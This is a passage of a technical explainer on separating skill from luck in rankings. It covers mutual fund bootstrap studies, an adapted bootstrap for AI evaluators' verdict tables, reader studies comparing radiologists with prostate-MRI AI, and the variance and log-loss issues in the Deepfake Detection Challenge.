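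Unequal risk distorts the ranking even if every fund's own luck follows a normal curve. The paper describes a thousand unskilled funds whose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.92 for 99% of the funds and 4 for the other 1%. The average variance is about 1, so an analysis that ignored the differences between funds would give them all a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many of the thousand would exceed each of two cut-offs by luck, with the cut-offs measured in standard errors of the average fund.

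| Cut-off | Normal curve | Actual mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 10 funds | 8.5 funds |
| 4 | 0.03 funds | 1.6 funds |

A researcher who relied on the normal curve would expect too many lucky funds at the lower cut-off and far too few at the higher one. Most of the funds are safe and seldom reach 2.33, while the ten risky ones can easily reach 4. The errors change with the mixture of funds. If 10% of the funds have a standard deviation of 2 and the rest 0.82, the normal curve predicts too few funds even at 2.33.

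Ranking funds by t-statistic removes this problem, since it divides each alpha by the fund's own standard error. Risky funds then have no better chance of reaching the top by luck than safe ones. It also helps with young funds, whose alphas vary widely because they are estimated from few months of returns. But a small advantage measured over a long time can produce a high t-statistic, so an investor would still want to see the alpha. Ranking by t-statistic also doesn't remove the irregular luck of individual funds, so the paper bootstraps the t-statistics as well.

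Some of the gap between the bootstrap and the standard test would remain even if luck followed a normal curve, though, because the standard test treats each fund as if someone had picked it in advance. The fund one tenth of the way down the ranking had a t-statistic of 1.36, which gives a p-value of about 0.09 on a standard one-sided test and 0.25 on the bootstrap. In any large group of unskilled funds with normally distributed luck, a tenth would score above 1.28, so a score of 1.36 at that rank is unremarkable.

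### Drawing the same months for every fund

Step 2 of the procedure redraws each fund's residuals separately. One artificial fund may get a residual from 1982 while another gets one from 1999 for the same month, so any tendency of funds to do well or badly together disappears. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, drew whole months instead. They subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns, drew 273 months at random with replacement from the 273 between January 1984 and September 2006, and used the same months for every fund and for the factors. If many funds held the same stocks in a bad month, they all do badly whenever that month is drawn.

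Fama and French ran 10,000 such simulations of 3,156 funds and found little sign of managers who could cover their costs. After fees, the fund at the 95th percentile had a t-statistic of 1.53, compared with an average of 1.72 at that percentile in the simulations. Before fees, the real figure rose to 2.05, higher than in 89% of the simulations. They concluded that some managers have skill, but that the spread in true alpha before fees is only about 1.25% a year.

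The standard error of a fund's alpha averages 3.4% a year, which makes a spread of 1.25% in true alpha very hard to see. The formula for retesting high scorers in the lie-detection example divides the variance of ability, 1.25², by the observed variance, about 1.25² + 3.4². The result, 0.12, is the fraction of measured alpha expected to carry over. A fund with a typical standard error and a measured alpha of 10% a year would have an expected true alpha of about 1.2%, before fees.

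The two papers covered different years and included different funds, so Fama and French also applied their method to 1975 to 2002. Kosowski and colleagues had found that the actual t-statistic at the 95th percentile was higher than the simulated one in more than 99% of their simulations. Fama and French got 82% when they kept the same rules for including funds but redrew the funds jointly, and 68% when they used their own rules, which admit funds with shorter records. Most of the apparent certainty therefore came from redrawing the funds separately.

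When there are many funds, even very weak correlation between them makes the percentiles of their t-statistics vary much more between simulations. With 1,788 independent unskilled funds, the t-statistic at the 95th percentile would have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across simulations, because the luck of so many funds averages out. If every pair of funds had a correlation of 0.02, the standard deviation would be 0.15. In Fama and French's rerun, the real funds' t-statistic at the 95th percentile was 0.28 above the simulated average. That gap is more than five standard deviations if the funds are independent, but fewer than two if they are correlated this weakly.

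### Two bootstraps on the same British funds

*New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) ran both bootstraps on the same funds, which removed the differences in data. They used 552 British stock funds with at least eight months of returns between 1998 and 2008. The results below are for returns before management fees, and the intervals contain the middle 90% of the simulations.

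| | Real funds | Separate redrawing | Joint redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average t-statistic at the 95th percentile | 2.25 | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| Interval at the 99th percentile | 3.08 | 1.77 to 3.06 | 1.43 to 3.36 |

The averages are close because sharing luck between funds does not change each fund's expected performance, and therefore hardly changes the expected result at a given rank. It does make that result vary more, though. Joint redrawing makes the interval 1.5 times as wide at the 99th percentile and nearly three times as wide at the 10th, where there are more funds to average over.

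The top 1% of British funds are therefore just outside the range of luck in one bootstrap and well inside it in the other. Blake and colleagues attribute the narrow intervals to separate redrawing, which gives some funds a month from a rising market and others a month from a falling one within the same simulation, so the differences cancel. After management fees, the British funds did not beat luck at any percentile under either method.

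### Tests with a known answer

A method with wider intervals raises fewer false alarms, but it can also miss real skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, therefore tested both bootstraps on data where they knew which funds had skill. They took real fund returns, removed every fund's alpha, and then added a positive alpha to some funds. They also deleted months from some funds so that the mix of long and short records matched the real data.

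When no fund had skill, a test at the 5% level should have found skill in 5% of cases. With five years of data, the test that redrew each fund's returns separately found it in 8.5% of cases for the top fund and up to 23.2% for the 90th percentile. Over the full period from 1984 to 2018, a test at the 10% level gave false alarms in around 40% of cases at some percentiles.

Kosowski and colleagues had anticipated the objection about shared luck and reported that allowing for correlated residuals did not change their conclusions. But Harvey and Liu found that drawing the residuals jointly still gave too many false alarms if the factor returns stayed in their original order or were drawn separately. The residuals and factor returns have to be drawn together from the same months, as in Fama and French's method.

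Joint redrawing had the opposite fault of too often missing real skill. When one fund in twenty had real skill, a test at the 10% level detected that skill existed in at most 15% of cases. Funds with short records caused the problem. A fund that existed for 23 of the months in the sample might appear in 11 to about 42 of the months drawn. A t-statistic from a five-coefficient regression on 11 months is erratic and often enormous, and draws with extra months do little to offset this. These inflated t-statistics filled the top ranks of the simulations, and those of the real funds could not match them.

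Restricting the test to funds with 60 months of returns raised the detection rate to 22% and kept false alarms near their intended level. Harvey and Liu also propose a version that keeps funds with as few as 12 months. Each simulation drops the funds whose t-statistics fall outside their plausible range, about 15 of 2,876. They estimate each fund's range by redrawing only that fund's months. With either correction, they conclude that the evidence for skilled managers falls between the findings of the two original papers.

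A detection rate of 22% is still poor, and better statistics can't raise it much. In these tests, the best of the truly skilled funds had an average t-statistic of 2.94, compared with 2.65 for the best of the unskilled funds. The highest alpha among the unskilled funds was larger on average than the highest among the skilled, because there were many more unskilled funds.

### Venture capitalists and a formula for each rank

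Luck is even harder to rule out in venture capital (investment in young companies) because a few huge successes dominate the results. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen compared 8,249 investors with a null model that needs no regression in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026). They replaced each company in an investor's portfolio with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this a thousand times. They measured success by how much money a company raised in its next funding round relative to the current one. High scores were no more common among the real portfolios than among the random ones.

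They also give a formula for the luck to expect at each rank. If N investors draw their results independently from the same distribution, the probability density of the k-th best result at the value x is proportional to

S(x)^(k−1) × ρ(x) × F(x)^(N−k)

where ρ(x) is the density of a single result at x, S(x) is the chance of a result above x and F(x) the chance of one at or below it. In words, k − 1 investors must do better than x, one must land on it, and the remaining N − k must do worse. Even the best real portfolios did not exceed what this formula predicts for their ranks.

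The formula is quicker than simulating a ranking, but it again assumes that investors' results are independent. Investors who join the same funding round hold the same company, so they share some of their luck. The formula also draws everyone's results from one pooled distribution, although a portfolio of two companies varies more than one of twenty, and ranking raw multiples does not correct for that. Randomly replacing companies may be more useful to evaluators than the formula. Reassigning an auditor's flags at random among items of the same type and difficulty would show how many faults the auditor would find by knowing only where faults are common.

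### The same method for a table of verdicts

We can treat each evaluator as a fund and each item as a month. The papers on funds do not cover right and wrong verdicts, so the procedure below is adapted from their method and is not a published one. Suppose 30 evaluators have judged the same 200 items, and we want to know whether any of them is better than the group.

1. For each item, subtract the share of evaluators who got it right from each evaluator's own score of 1 or 0. If 24 of the 30 were right, each of them gets 0.2 and the other six get −0.8. An evaluator's average over all items is its lead over the group.
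2. Divide each lead by its standard error, and sort the resulting t-statistics.
3. Subtract each evaluator's lead from all its entries in the table. Everyone now has a lead of exactly zero, as the null model requires, but the pattern of shared mistakes remains.
4. Draw 200 items at random with replacement, taking the whole row for each item.
5. Work out every evaluator's lead and t-statistic on the drawn items, and sort them.
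6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten thousand times, and compare the real t-statistic at each rank with the simulated ones.

To compare the evaluators with a fixed benchmark, such as the 50% expected from guessing, one subtracts the benchmark, rather than the group's average, from each score in step 1.

Keeping rows whole in step 4 corresponds to Fama and French's use of the same months for every fund. Dividing by the standard error matters most if some evaluators have judged fewer items than others, because those evaluators would otherwise dominate both ends of the ranking. Evaluators with few items can also cause the problem that Harvey and Liu found with short-lived funds, so it is safest to require a minimum number of items from everyone.

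Nearly perfect evaluators need separate treatment. Against a fixed benchmark, an evaluator with one mistake on 50 items will have no mistakes in 36% of the redraws. Its scores then do not vary, so its standard error is zero and its t-statistic is undefined. A researcher could rank such evaluators by their plain scores or test them on harder items.

### Two opposite effects of shared mistakes

When evaluators make the same mistakes, some leads become more convincing and others less so. Suppose all 30 evaluators have a true accuracy of 70%. On 200 items, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.24 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the formula for ranks gives an expected top score 2.04 standard errors, or 6.6 points, above the average. Luck alone would therefore give the winner a score of about 76.6%.

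If the evaluators' errors correlate at 0.4, each evaluator's luck can be treated as the sum of a shared part, with 40% of the variance, and a private part, with the other 60%. The shared part cancels out of the winner's lead over the group, as it does in a paired comparison. The private part has a standard deviation of √0.6 × 3.24, or 2.5 points, and 2.04 times this is 5.1 points. A lead of 8 points over the group is therefore stronger evidence of skill when the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes.

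A fixed benchmark stays the same when the items are hard, so comparing scores with it does not remove the shared part of the luck. The variance of the best score, in squared standard errors, is about 0.25 if errors are independent. With correlated errors it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.55, so the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.74 standard errors. The table gives the results in percentage points.

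| | Expected lead over the group, independent | Expected lead, correlated at 0.4 | Chance spread of the score, independent | Chance spread, correlated at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evaluator | 6.6 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Third-best evaluator | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Average of all 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Correlated errors lower the best evaluator's expected score but make it vary more. These two effects nearly cancel when the score is compared with a benchmark. A cut-off that gives 5% false alarms when errors are independent gives about 4% when they correlate at 0.4. For the third-best evaluator, wrongly assuming independence raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%. The group average is affected most, since its spread due to chance more than triples.

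Harvey and Liu also found fewer false alarms for the top fund than for the 90th percentile. False alarms are therefore less likely when testing only the winner, as the economist Halbert White's Reality Check does, than when claiming that the top tenth of a ranking must contain real skill or that several AI auditors all beat a fixed standard on the same items.

### The share of winners who are lucky

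Rejecting the null model for a whole ranking shows that somebody has skill, but not who. If nine of the 29 funds above 10% a year got there by luck, the lucky share is 9/29, or 31%. At a lower bar of 7% a year, Kosowski and colleagues put the share at about half. Both figures estimate the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of lucky performers among those declared skilled.

The figure of nine is based on the assumption that all 1,788 funds have a true alpha of zero. Many probably have a negative alpha after fees, which makes a lucky win less likely. A better estimate therefore requires the number of funds whose alpha really is zero. In 2010, Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers introduced a way to estimate this number for mutual funds. Their method uses the p-values far from 0. P-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null model is true but cluster near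 0 when it is false, so those far from 0 should come almost entirely from funds with zero alpha.

Suppose 1,000 auditors take a test with a benchmark of 70%, and we calculate a two-sided p-value for each. If 320 of the p-values are above 0.6, and auditors exactly at the benchmark would have 40% of theirs in that range, there must be about 320/0.4, or 800, such auditors. By luck, 5% of these will have a p-value below 0.05, and half of those, or 20 auditors, will have scored above the benchmark. If 60 auditors in all scored significantly above the benchmark, the false discovery rate among them is 20/60, or 33%.

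Angie Andrikogiannopoulou and Filippos Papakonstantinou objected that the method lacks power, meaning that it often misses real skill, because performers with a small advantage also produce large p-values. An auditor whose true accuracy is one standard error above the benchmark has a 25% chance of a p-value above 0.6, compared with 40% for an auditor exactly at the benchmark. The method therefore counts the better auditor as 0.63 of an auditor without skill. If all 1,000 auditors had this advantage, the method would still estimate that about 630 of them had no skill.

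The problem is worse for funds. With Fama and French's average standard error of 3.4% a year, a fund with a true alpha of 1.25% is 0.37 standard errors from zero, and the method would count it as 0.94 of a fund without skill. Many managers could therefore have a little skill even if the method estimates a large share of zero-alpha funds. Barras and his colleagues contested the size of the problem in a 2022 reply. Harvey and Liu expect that any method that successfully guards against false positives in this kind of data will probably have low power, because skilled funds are hard to tell from lucky ones.

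Researchers who test AI evaluators can get more data by adding items, while fund researchers have to wait years for more returns. A 3.2-point advantage is one standard error on 200 items but two on 800. With 800 items, an auditor who has that advantage would add only 0.16 to the method's estimate of how many auditors lack skill.

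## Radiologists and an AI system reading the same scans

Researchers who compare radiologists with an AI system can reduce the role of luck in their result by adding scans or radiologists. Every reading takes an expert's time, so it matters which helps more. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Their standard design is the multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers judge the same cases and the analysis accounts for luck in which readers and cases were chosen. The COMET Initiative's *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* describes this design as the established way to evaluate imaging AI before hospitals deploy it.

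*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest studies of this kind. Its AI system reached an AUC of 0.91 on 400 prostate MRI scans, and 62 radiologists averaged 0.86 on the same scans.

### The PI-CAI study

The researchers collected 10,207 scans from hospitals in the Netherlands and Norway and set 1,000 aside for testing, including the 400 that the radiologists read. The task was to find clinically significant cancer, meaning Gleason grade group 2 or higher. The ground truth came from tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up. The radiologists came from 45 centres in 20 countries and, like the AI, gave each patient a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

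Each radiologist read about 100 of the 400 scans. The organisers randomly assigned scans and readers to four blocks, and each radiologist read only the scans in one block. This produced 6,174 usable readings. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024) describes this design and uses the same readings to compare two scanning protocols.

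The main test was for non-inferiority, meaning that the AI's AUC was not below the radiologists' by more than a set margin of 0.05. A test for superiority followed, and the AI passed both. The 95% confidence interval for its lead began at 0.02. If the AI and the radiologists had read separate sets of scans, the published intervals for their scores would imply a standard error of about 0.024 for the lead, and its interval would have begun close to zero. Using the same scans reduced the standard error to about 0.015.

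At their usual cut-off, the radiologists had a hit rate of 89.4% and a false-alarm rate of 42.3%. The AI raised about half as many false alarms at the same hit rate.

The AI did less well against the reports that hospital radiologists had written for all 1,000 test scans. At a hit rate of 96.1%, its false-alarm rate was 31.1%, compared with 31.0% for the reports. Saha and colleagues state that this did not confirm non-inferiority, although the interval for the difference stayed within the margin, which is normally enough. For the reader study's AUC comparison, the competition's plan, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI*, also required the AI to be ahead. A similar rule for the comparison with the reports would explain why non-inferiority was not confirmed.

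The hospital radiologists knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues, so they had more information than the 62 radiologists in the reader study. Their reports also influenced who had a biopsy, which biases the ground truth somewhat in their favour. The AI's 0.05 lead is therefore only over radiologists working alone at an online workstation.

Another reason for caution is that the AI combined the five best algorithms from an open competition. Under the plan, the organisers chose those five by their scores on the same 1,000 test scans, so picking winners from many entries inflated the AI's score somewhat. The effect on its AUC is probably well below 0.05, because an AUC of 0.91 on 1,000 scans has a standard error of about 0.011, and algorithms that read the same scans share much of that error.

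### Variance from readers, cases and their interaction

Suppose R radiologists and an AI all judge the same C cases, and each reading gets a paired score of +1, 0 or −1. The average is the AI's lead over the average radiologist, and its variance is

s_r/R + s_c/C + s_rc/(RC)

The first variance, s_r, measures how much the AI's true lead differs from one radiologist to another. The second, s_c, measures how much its lead over the average radiologist differs from case to case. The interaction, s_rc, is the remaining variance, which comes from effects such as a radiologist being good at one unusual kind of scan, and from any inconsistency in the answers.

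Let s_r be 0.0016, s_c 0.16 and s_rc 0.10. With 10 readers and 100 cases, the three terms are 0.00016, 0.0016 and 0.0001. They sum to 0.00186, so the standard error is √0.00186, or 4.3 percentage points.

| Readers | Cases | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 3.2 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 1.3 |

Doubling the number of readers hardly helps here, because they would all read the same 100 scans. Treating the 1,000 readings as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points, making a 10-point lead look like six standard errors instead of 2.3. Extra readers become as useful as extra cases only when the first two terms are equal, which happens at 1,000 cases when there are 10 readers.

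The PI-CAI readings show how strongly radiologists' mistakes overlap. If two readers are each right with probability p and their errors have a correlation of r, they agree with probability

1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists were right on 58.1% of the scans without significant cancer and that pairs of them agreed on 65.8%. If their errors were independent, pairs would agree on 51.3%, so the correlation between their errors (r) is about 0.30. On scans with significant cancer, they were right on 89.5% and pairs agreed on 88.7%, which gives an r of about 0.40. A median of 18 radiologists read each scan. By the formula for effective sample size, 18 readers with a correlation of 0.30 are equivalent to about three independent readers.

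Dividing the readers into blocks makes the estimate more precise without changing how many scans each radiologist reads. With the variances in the example, 40 radiologists who all read the same 100 scans give a standard error of 4.1 points. If they split into four groups of ten and each group reads a different 100 scans, the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

The blocks make it harder to rank the radiologists, though, because readers in different blocks never saw the same scans. An AUC of 0.86 measured on 100 scans, a third of them with cancer, also has a standard error of about 0.044. If all 62 radiologists were equally good and their luck were independent, we would expect the highest score to be about 0.10 above the average. Sharing scans within a block reduces that gap somewhat, but a few radiologists could easily score above the AI's 0.91 without being better than it.

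### Testing a difference between AUCs

The formula above applies to averages, but an AUC compares pairs of cases, so it needs other methods. The simplest is DeLong's test, introduced in 1988, which compares two AUCs on the same cases:

1. For each scan with cancer, find the share of cancer-free scans to which the first evaluator gave a lower suspicion score. For each cancer-free scan, find the share of scans with cancer that got a higher one. Ties count half.
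2. Do the same for the second evaluator, and subtract its share from the first evaluator's on every scan.
3. Divide the variance of these differences among the scans with cancer by the number of such scans. Do the same for the cancer-free scans, and add the two results.

The sum estimates the variance of the difference between the AUCs. It includes only the luck in which cases were sampled, so we can use it to test whether the AI beats one particular radiologist, but not whether it beats radiologists in general.

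Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published a method in 1995 that also allows for the choice of readers. Both Twilt and colleagues' 2024 comparison and the 2025 study described below use it. The method models the AUC of reader j under condition i, such as with or without AI help, as

A_ij = μ + t_i + R_j + (tR)_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, t_i the effect of the condition and R_j the reader's general ability. The term (tR)_ij allows the condition to help some readers more than others. The error e_ij is the luck of the cases, and the errors are correlated because everyone reads the same ones. The model uses three covariances, which measure how far two errors tend to move together:

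- Cov1 is for the same reader under two conditions. A scan that misleads a radiologist without AI help may do so again with it.
- Cov2 is for two readers under the same condition.
- Cov3 is for two readers under different conditions, who have only the cases in common.

The textbook chapter *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* gives the original test statistic. For two conditions and J readers, it amounts to estimating the variance of the average gain as

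S²/J + 2(Cov2 − Cov3)

where S² is the variance of the individual readers' gains. More readers reduce the first term, but only more cases reduce the second. Cov1 does not appear because S² already reflects it. The estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 can come out negative by chance, and Stephen Hillis later added a constraint that prevents this from making the total negative. McKinney (2022), in *Comparing human and AI performance in medical machine learning*, released software that applies the method to a single algorithm and a panel of readers.

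*Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (2012) notes that the method requires a specific covariance structure, in which Cov2 is the same in both conditions. This may not hold if the AI's suggestions lead many radiologists to the same mistake. Hillis (2013), in *A Marginal-Mean ANOVA Approach for Analyzing Multireader Multicase Radiological Imaging Data*, pointed out that the method had been formally derived only for studies in which every reader judges every case under every condition. PI-CAI's blocks do not fit that design, so they need an extended version of the method.

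An older method, published by Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz in 1992, uses the jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time. If A is the AUC on all C cases and A₋ₖ is the AUC without case k, that case gets the pseudovalue

C × A − (C − 1) × A₋ₖ

For a plain average, the pseudovalue is the score on case k. For an AUC, it reflects how much the case contributed. The evaluator in the first section gave two faulty items 0.9 and 0.6 and three sound ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, for an AUC of 5/6. Without the sound item at 0.7, the AUC would be 1, so that item's pseudovalue is 5 × 5/6 − 4 × 1, or 0.17. The sound item at 0.3 gets 1.17. The method then analyses the pseudovalues as if they were ordinary scores, splitting their variance between readers, cases and conditions. It gives the same test statistic as Obuchowski and Rockette's method if their method also uses the jackknife to estimate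 covariances and both methods handle negative estimates in the same way.

A bootstrap needs less algebra. It redraws both readers and cases, keeps the scores that the drawn readers gave the drawn cases, and recalculates the AUCs. But drawing both at once counts the reader-by-case interaction about three times in the variance instead of once. With 10 readers and 100 cases in the earlier example, the bootstrap gives 4.5 points instead of 4.3. It also understates the reader term when there are few readers. With three, one redraw in nine consists of the same person three times, and the reader term is a third too small on average. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* had only three radiologists and used jackknife covariances.

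### Radiologists using the AI

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 61 readers' performance with and without the PI-CAI system. The study divided 360 scans from the PI-CAI test set, none of which the earlier panel had seen, into six groups of 60. Each reader judged one group twice, once with the AI's output and once without, at least four weeks apart. The average AUC was 0.882 without the AI and 0.916 with it, a gain of 3.3 points (interval 1.8 to 4.9).

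Less experienced readers gained 5.3 points and experts gained 1.8. The AI scored 0.947 on its own, so the readers would have done better on average by adopting its scores. They had only a short training session with the system, and Twilt and colleagues suggest that more practice might have helped.

The AI's score also depended on which scans were drawn. It scored 0.91 on 400 scans from the test set and 0.947 on 360 others. The radiologists' average on comparable images also rose, from 0.853 to 0.882, so the second set was probably easier. The AI's lead over unassisted radiologists changed much less than its score, growing from about 5.7 points to 6.5.

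Smaller studies have had less encouraging results. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six readers judged scans of 100 patients and scored 0.87 with help from a commercial AI and 0.86 without it (p = 0.734). These rounded figures imply a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 3.3 points.

*Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* found that AI help lowered radiologists' average hit rate from 90.2% to 84.5% and their false-alarm rate from 40.3% to 32.2%. For less experienced readers, a McNemar test on pooled readings gave a p-value of 0.012 for the drop in hit rate. Pooling counts two radiologists' misses of the same cancer as independent evidence, so a p-value that accounted for this overlap would probably be higher.

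*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), published in the January 2026 issue of *The Lancet Oncology*, later compared an AI with a slightly larger panel of 68 radiologists on CT scans of 391 patients. The AI had an AUC of 0.92 versus 0.88 for the radiologists, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001).

### Fixed readers and random readers

A study of 62 radiologists can support a claim about those 62 people or about radiologists like them. Statisticians call the readers fixed for the first kind of claim and random for the second. According to Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, studies usually aim for a result that generalises to the populations of both readers and cases.

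Treating readers as fixed removes the term s_r/R, because the same people would read any new cases. In the earlier example, this lowers the standard error from 4.3 points to 4.1. The choice matters more when there are many cases. With 10 readers and 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.8 points if the readers are random and 1.3 if they are fixed.

Researchers often make this choice without mentioning it. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) observes that when studies pool their readers' hit rates and false-alarm rates, the confidence intervals almost always account for the number of cases but not the number of readers. In the follow-up to PI-CAI, for example, Saha and colleagues plan to check whether a new AI agrees with the standard diagnosis about as often as "a randomly chosen radiologist" would. They estimate the radiologist's rate at 68.6%, and they calculate its standard error, about 1.5 points,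 by resampling the cases but not the 62 readers. The omission matters little with so many readers. If radiologists' true rates varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, including the readers would raise the standard error to 1.8.

Even a correct random-reader analysis generalises only to readers like those who took part. In PI-CAI, 46 of the 62 radiologists met a European standard for experts. These experts averaged 0.869 and the others averaged 0.833, so the overall average of 0.86 may be too high for hospitals with less experienced staff.

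AI evaluators make the choice harder because researchers don't sample them from a population. A researcher who tests five AI judges usually picks well-known, accessible models. Some may come from the same company or have been trained on similar data, and next year's models may behave differently from all five. A random-reader formula will still produce a standard error, but it is unclear which AI judges it applies to.

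Suppose a new prompt raises the accuracy of five AI judges by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 points, measured on so many items that chance variation from the items is negligible. If the judges are fixed, the prompt clearly helped these five, by an average of 4 points. If they are treated as a random sample, the standard error is 1.6 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4. The interval includes zero, even though every judge improved, because five judges are too few to estimate precisely how widely the gains vary.

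The fixed analysis is usually easier to defend, provided the claim names the models and versions tested. Some parts of an AI evaluator can still reasonably be treated as random, such as repeated answers or prompt wordings drawn from a defined set. The PI-CAI plan called for training each of the five finalists five to ten times on the same data, so that no conclusion would rest on a single "lucky" run. Testing several trained copies in this way can support a claim about the algorithm and its training method, rather than only about one copy.

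## Thousands of deepfake detectors on one test set

The PI-CAI study compared one AI system with 62 radiologists, while the Deepfake Detection Challenge compared 35,109 detectors submitted by 2,114 participants. The challenge ran from December 2019 to March 2020. Facebook and its partners offered $1 million in prizes for software that recognises deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. Participants could follow their scores on a public leaderboard hosted by Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests.

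The public leaderboard ranked detectors on 4,000 ten-second clips. After the deadline, the organisers chose the winners by running the detectors on 10,000 hidden clips. Half the clips in each test were deepfakes. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public test scored 82.56%, while the overall winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% on the hidden test. His model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the models that finished second to fifth had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

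The post calls the two percentages accuracy, but Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), published two weeks later, calls them average precision, which is the share of flagged videos that are fake, averaged over many cut-offs. The two percentages also come from different models, so they don't show how far any one detector's performance fell.

### A score with heavy tails

The organisers ranked the detectors by log loss instead. A detector gives each video a probability of being fake, and its loss on that video is

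−ln(q)

where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The score is the average loss, and lower is better. An answer of 50% costs 0.69 whether the video is real or fake. At 99% confidence, a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 4.6. A wrong answer at 99.9% costs 6.9, and at 100% the loss is infinite unless the contest caps it.

Log loss depends on how often a detector is right and on whether its confidence is justified. A detector that is right 65% of the time scores 0.65 if its confidence is always 65% and 1.62 if it is always 99%. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60% of submissions scored 0.69 or better on the hidden test. The other 40% would have scored better by giving every video a 50% chance of being fake.

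A few confident mistakes can decide such a ranking. Seferbekov won with 0.42798 against 0.42842 for the runner-up, team WM. Changing one right answer at 99% confidence into a wrong one adds about 4.6/10,000, or 0.00046, to the average, so one such mistake could have dropped him to second place, and twenty would have put him behind the fifth-place team.

Rare errors with very large losses also make confidence intervals unreliable. Suppose a detector's losses average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, except that one answer in 200 is wrong at 99.9% confidence and has a loss of 6.9. Its true average loss is 0.134. A test of 400 videos will contain two of these errors on average, but 13% of such tests will contain none. In those tests, the detector's average loss will be about 0.10, and the normal formula will give a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.11, far below the true average.

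The bootstrap fails in the same way, because redrawing from 400 videos that include no extreme error can never produce one. If exactly one video has an extreme error, about 37% of the redraws leave it out and the rest include it one or more times, so the redrawn scores fall into separate clumps depending on how often that video was drawn.

The number of extreme errors matters more here than the number of videos. On 10,000 videos, this detector would make about 50 extreme errors, enough for both methods to work reasonably well. When there are fewer, a researcher can cap the loss, though this also reduces the penalty for overconfidence. Reporting the AUC alongside log loss also helps, because the AUC depends only on the order of the suspicion scores.

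### Why the ranking changed

Half of the hidden test consisted of clips from the internet. The other half, like the whole public test, came from footage of paid actors, with deepfakes that the organisers had made themselves. Dolhansky and colleagues give the log loss of the top five on each half:

| Entrant | Public rank | Hidden test | Actor clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
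| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

All five had losses three to four times as high on the internet clips, where Seferbekov did barely better than answering 50% for every clip and NTechLab did worse. The new kind of video therefore explains most of the fall in scores. Luck in which clips were drawn is too small to explain it. An accuracy of 82.56% on 4,000 clips has a standard error of 0.6 points, and even the luckiest of 2,114 equally good detectors would be expected to score only about 2 points above its true accuracy.

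The mix of videos also helped decide who won. NTechLab had the lowest loss of the five on actor clips and the highest on internet clips. The losses in the table imply that NTechLab would have led these five if internet clips had made up less than about 26% of the test, WM if they had made up between about 26% and 49%, and Seferbekov if they had made up more.

But the internet clips can't explain every change. WM ranked 33 places below Seferbekov on the public leaderboard, yet beat him on the hidden actor clips. The organisers had made those clips in much the same way as the public test clips, except that they showed new people and some had filters the public test lacked, such as a dog mask. Luck or tuning to the public clips may have contributed. WM's final model may also have differed from the one ranked on the public leaderboard, since each team could enter two models for the final evaluation.

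We would need the loss on every clip to measure how much luck affected the final order. If each detector's losses had a standard deviation of 0.7, and the losses of any two detectors correlated at 0.8, the gap between two detectors on 10,000 clips would have a standard error of 0.0044. That is ten times Seferbekov's lead over WM and about half his lead over The Medics, so the order of the top five would be mostly luck. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) similarly suggests that removing a few fakes or adding slightly more blur could change the order.

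The third possible cause is repeated tuning. Participants submitted an average of about 17 models each and could keep any change that raised their public score, including changes that helped only on those 4,000 clips. The cleanest way to measure this effect is to test the same models on fresh clips of the same kind. The hidden actor clips nearly fit that description, although their new filters may have made them somewhat harder.

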